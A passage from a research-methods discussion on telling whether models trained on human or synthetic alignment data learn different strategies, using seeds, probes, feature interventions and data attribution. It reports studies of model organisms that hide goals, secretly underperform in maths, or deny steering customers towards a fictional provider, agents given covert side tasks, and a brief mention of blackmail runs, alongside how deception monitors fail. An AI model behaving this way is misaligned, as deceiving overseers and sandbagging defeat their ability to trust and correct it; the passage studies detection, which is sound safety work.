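|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 18 | 26 | 22 | 31 | 23 | 24 |
| one teacher model | 29 | 37 | 25 | 33 | 36 | 32 |

On average, the copies trained on the teacher's answers rely on alarming words 8 points more than those trained on human answers. But two copies trained on the same human answers can differ by 13 points, and two seeds from the same row typically differ by about 6. A study with one run per source might have compared a human-trained copy at 31 with a teacher-trained copy at 25 and reached the opposite conclusion.

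Averaging over seeds makes the gap easier to interpret. The standard deviations of the two rows are $s_H = 4.8$ and $s_M = 5.0$, so the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_H^2}{5} + \frac{s_M^2}{5}} \approx 3.1$$

The gap is 2.6 times its standard error. If the source made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, or about a quarter of the time with one seed per source and the same spread. Real runs can vary this much, as Conmy's repeated blackmail runs did.

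Running more seeds can't show that the result holds for synthetic data in general. Suppose the other two teachers' averages were 15 and 49. The three teachers still average 32, but the human figure of 24 lies well inside their range, and the standard error of the teachers' average is about 10 points. The experiment would have shown only that the original teacher differs from this group of human writers. A more general conclusion would require more teachers and more than one group of human writers.

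### Prompts on which the strategies disagree

The easiest check is to give both models prompts for which the candidate strategies would produce different answers, such as the balloon and grandmother questions. If the models' answers differ more than those of two models trained on the same data with different random seeds, their decision rules differ somewhere.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares OLMo 2 7B just before and just after DPO. Both versions refused to write a message spreading lies about a competitor. When the request added a 50-word limit, the earlier version still refused but the later one complied. The pattern held on average over 120 prompts from a collection of real chats, with 100 responses to each. Testing only plain harmful requests would have missed this difference.

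The prompts don't show why the later version complies. It may have learned to follow formatting instructions whatever the request, or it may recognise the harm less well when a prompt has several parts. Researchers can write more prompts to distinguish between these two explanations, but they can only test explanations they have thought of.

The training data can suggest where to look. Bhalla and colleagues developed a way to predict from a preference dataset what DPO will change, before any training:

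1. Run both answers in every pair through the starting model, and use an SAE to record which features are active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together, and group pairs whose answers involve similar features.
3. For each group of pairs, measure whether a group of features appears more in the preferred answers or in the rejected ones, relative to the rest of the dataset.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on Dolci, the preference dataset behind Olmo 3, and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed across the whole dataset, and 58% of the variation in changes tied to a particular kind of prompt.

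Nobody would have written a test for some of the predicted changes. General tests found little change in sycophancy after DPO, but the model had started to praise users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a cluster of training pairs about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answers described the scene in detail and the rejected ones were refusals. After training, the model readily complied with such requests.

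In the matched experiment, researchers could run this analysis on the human-labelled and AI-labelled versions of the same pairs, and write test prompts for the groups where the two sets of labels disagree most. Bhalla and colleagues checked their predictions on prompts from the training dataset, so the 90% doesn't measure how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. The features describe what the answers contain, so the method predicts a change in behaviour rather than strategy. The study also had no human-data arm.

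### Probes trained on one model and tested on another

Researchers can use a probe to test whether two models represent a property in the same way. For example, they train the probe to detect harm from the activations of a model trained on human answers, then apply it unchanged to a model trained on synthetic answers. If it works about as well there as on the first model retrained with a different random seed, the two models represent harm in roughly the same direction.

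If a harm probe trained on the first model fails on the second, the second model may not represent harm in a form that a probe can read, or it may represent harm in a different direction. Training a new probe on the second model distinguishes these cases, because the new probe will work only if the information is there. A failed transfer is less surprising for refusal than for truthfulness. Between a base model and its post-trained version, the truthfulness direction stays much the same and transfers well, while the refusal direction changes and transfers poorly.

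Both models must read the same text, so most of it will be off-policy, meaning that the model under study didn't write it. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI tested whether probes trained on off-policy text still detect what a model does by itself. They collected 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier. About three quarters came from existing datasets, with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" added at the end. No model they probed had written more than 3% of the text, and most had written none.

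They then tested the probes on agents secretly instructed to carry out a side task. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probes reached an AUC of 98.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% on another. The strongest language models that monitored only the agents' actions reached 97.7% and 97.6%. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset.

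So probes trained on largely artificial text can work on a model's own behaviour in long tasks, which is encouraging for the matched experiment. But each model had its own probe, so these results don't show whether a probe can transfer from one model to another. None of the comparisons involved human and synthetic alignment data.

### When probes fail

Probes can fail badly when the test differs in some ways from their training data. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) reports that a standard deception probe had an AUC of 0.374, which is below chance, on questions about known facts from the MASK honesty test. The probe therefore tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. The paper also raises the concern that probes may flag harmless role-play.

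Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a lie detector during preference labelling to send suspicious answers to trusted reviewers. Undetected deception fell from 34% for a 1B model to 14% for a 405B one, but the method was brittle when the detector's training data differed from the fine-tuning data. Switching between human-written and model-written answers creates such a difference, so a detector trained on one source may do worse on the other even if models trained on the two sources deceive equally often.

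Traits that come from training seem harder to detect than those that come from instructions in the prompt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait, in this case a hidden belief that they denied holding. Every detector based on internal activity or on the probabilities of the model's answers did much worse on them than on models that had been told to lie. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, partly because the team had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

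Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results with seven existing model organisms of this kind and one of their own. Their probe reached an AUC between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight. They kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning, which probably made the task easier. Comparing the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" worked about as well, with a median AUC of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%.

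The probe did worst on a model trained to underperform secretly in maths, with an AUC of 63%. The AUC rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The team argues that without the example, the model may not believe it has a hidden goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie. That is plausible, but it also shows how hard it is to interpret a failed probe.

Results can depend on context even when the weights stay the same. The team's own model organism steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials of this goal when the system prompt described an enterprise customer, but only 2% when the prompt described a free user. Researchers comparing two data sources should therefore test both models under several system prompts, since a strategy might be active under only some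 of them.

False positives are also a problem. In the tests on agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 1% of honest steps. If errors were independent, an honest run of 50 steps would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. In the longer set of tasks, they needed a more specific question to keep false positives down. Changing the wording of the question changed the AUC by up to 0.33 for a 2B model, but by at most 0.06 for models in the same family with 9B parameters or more. The small model's sensitivity to wording is a problem for the matched experiment, because dozens of training runs are affordable only with a fairly small model.

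Reusing similar material in training and testing can hide all these failures. *what happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* warns that the usual check, testing a probe on held-out examples, may overstate its reliability when related scenarios appear in both the training and test sets. Researchers should hold out whole families of scenarios instead. *SynthDeception* (2026), a newer dataset from FAR.AI, offers more realistic scenarios from several fields for such tests, though they are entirely synthetic as well.

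Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it to answer. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The persona shifted the readings of a truth probe, and the models called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth directions explained little of this effect, since removing them reduced it by only 0% to 13%. Another probe, placed where the model writes its answer, correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

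Ghosh is confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Even if a harm direction transfers perfectly between two models, it might not affect what either model refuses.

### Changing the same feature in both models

To find out which features a model uses, researchers have to intervene on them. They remove a feature from both models, or add it to both, and compare how much each model's decisions change. They need to repeat this with random directions of the same size as a baseline.

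The comparison also needs the right scale. Suppose removing a feature lowers refusals from 98% to 87% in one model and from 50% to 12% in another. The falls are 11 and 38 points, so the second model seems to rely on the feature far more. But if $p_m$ is model $m$'s refusal rate and $p_m^{-f}$ is its rate with feature $f$ removed, the change in log-odds is

$$R_m(f) = \log\frac{p_m}{1-p_m} - \log\frac{p_m^{-f}}{1-p_m^{-f}}$$

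and this is about 2 for both. The first model just started further from the point where a small push changes many decisions. Comparing models with equal refusal rates avoids most of this problem.

Bhalla and colleagues have already compared differently trained models this way. They took a refusal direction from the model before DPO, added it at increasing strengths to models trained with different methods, and plotted how often each one refused. The curves were S-shaped, as the log-odds picture predicts. One of the training methods added the refusal direction to the preferred answers, and the resulting model responded more weakly to it.

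A weaker response could mean that the model relies less on refusal features, or only that its refusal direction has moved. When the team computed a new direction from the trained model, the response was still weaker, but by less. So the move seems to explain only part of the change. A comparison of human and synthetic data would need both versions of the test, one using the direction from the shared starting model and one using a direction computed from each trained model.

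A single feature can have a large effect. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, compared the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. Their crosscoder reserves some features for each model. When they multiplied the contribution of one feature reserved for the trained model by 32, the share of prompts on which that model named a correct tool rose by 65 percentage points. With an ordinary crosscoder, a similar gain of 70 points took 33 features. These figures come from 40 prompts, so the margin of error is about 17 points either way.

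Several details limit what the experiment shows about strategy:

- Passing the trained model's activity through a crosscoder, without changing any feature, already raised its score from 19% to 50% on average. Researchers who use a crosscoder to intervene must therefore compare the result with this unchanged reconstruction and not with the original model.
- The same step raised the base model's score from 0% to 6.8%, so the shared features carried some of the ability too. Penalising the reserved features seemed to push more of it into the shared ones.
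- The most distinctive reserved features detected the fixed template of a tool call, not the idea of using a tool.
- Amplifying a feature shows that it can produce the behaviour. Showing that the model normally depends on it requires removing it.

A reserved feature has no counterpart in the other model by design, so it can't be removed from that model. Comparisons of how much models trained on the two data sources rely on a feature therefore depend mainly on features that both models share.

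Removing a feature can give misleading results even when the experiment is well controlled. Another feature may take over, so the model seems to have relied on the first one less than it did. Related features also tend to change together. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop DPO from increasing one formatting habit, such as bold text, most of their methods also reduced others, such as emoji and tables. Methods based on SAE features were more precise but weaker. If "alarming word" and "harm" overlap as much as "bold" and "table" do, removing one will partly remove the other, and the two strategies will be hard to tell apart. Combining the removal with prompts like the balloon question, which contain one cue without the other, would help.

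### Tracing the behaviour to training examples

Interventions show what a model relies on but not which training data caused that reliance. The controls in the matched experiment partly address this, because only the data source differs between the arms. Tracing the behaviour to particular training examples can narrow down the cause further, and can also be done on ordinary datasets that have no matched arm.

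Goodfire traced OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests in four steps:

1. Take prompts on which the versions before and after DPO respond differently. Run both responses through the earlier version, subtract one average activity from the other, and average the differences over the prompts.
2. For each of the 378,000 DPO pairs, subtract the activity for the rejected answer from the activity for the preferred one.
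3. Rank the pairs by how closely their difference matches the direction from the first step.
4. Change the highest-ranked pairs, repeat DPO from the same starting point, and measure the behaviour again.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| remove the data from 4 of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

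The last row is the most relevant because it connects a behaviour to the models that wrote the data. But it compares models with other models, and leaving out four of them also changes the amount and variety of the data. Replacing the answers worked better than removing the pairs, which fits what Engels and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found when they replaced Gemini's answers instead of deleting them.

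Retraining is essential to the method because similar activity doesn't prove that an example caused the behaviour. In one cluster, Goodfire found prompts on which the model had learned to comply, matched with training pairs that preferred refusal and so were meant to teach the opposite. When Goodfire removed only a small number of pairs, ranking them with a language-model judge or a gradient-based method worked better than ranking them with the probe.

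Researchers who look at only one stage of training can miss the cause of a behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four unwanted behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, but the improvement was statistically reliable for only one, invented links on sensitive topics. When they filtered out DPO examples of questionable fan fiction, that behaviour still increased somewhat. They later found a much larger cluster of such examples in the SFT data. Researchers comparing human and AI preference labels could likewise attribute a habit to the labels when the SFT answers had already taught it.

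These methods start from a known behaviour, but Rosser and colleagues also developed GradDiff, a gradient-based method that looks for an inherited trait without requiring the trait to be specified in advance. They tested it on paired data, in which a teacher with a planted attitude and a clean teacher answered the same prompts. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the work, the method pointed to British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history for teachers with a liking for the UK, Catholicism, Reagan and Stalin respectively. The summary also reports that a related method cut mentions of the planted subject from 63% to 31% by replacing 1% of the planted answers, compared with 61% for a random replacement. It adds that the methods were expensive and that the researchers consider their test unrealistically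 favourable.

A human answer and a model's answer to the same prompt form the same kind of pair, so researchers could try GradDiff on the matched experiment. But the planted and clean answers came from versions of one model and probably differed in little except the attitude. Human and model answers also differ in style, and GradDiff might mostly detect that difference. The reworded human answers would make a better comparison because they remove much of it.

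Tracing and retraining can establish that certain answers caused a behaviour, but not whether replacing them changed the model's strategy. For example, if replacing the traced answers with human ones reduced wrongful refusals, the model might have stopped relying on alarming words, or it might still rely on them but refuse less often overall. To tell which, researchers would have to remove the alarming-word feature again after retraining. If the feature's effect on refusals had shrunk by more than it varies between seeds, the data source would have changed the strategy.
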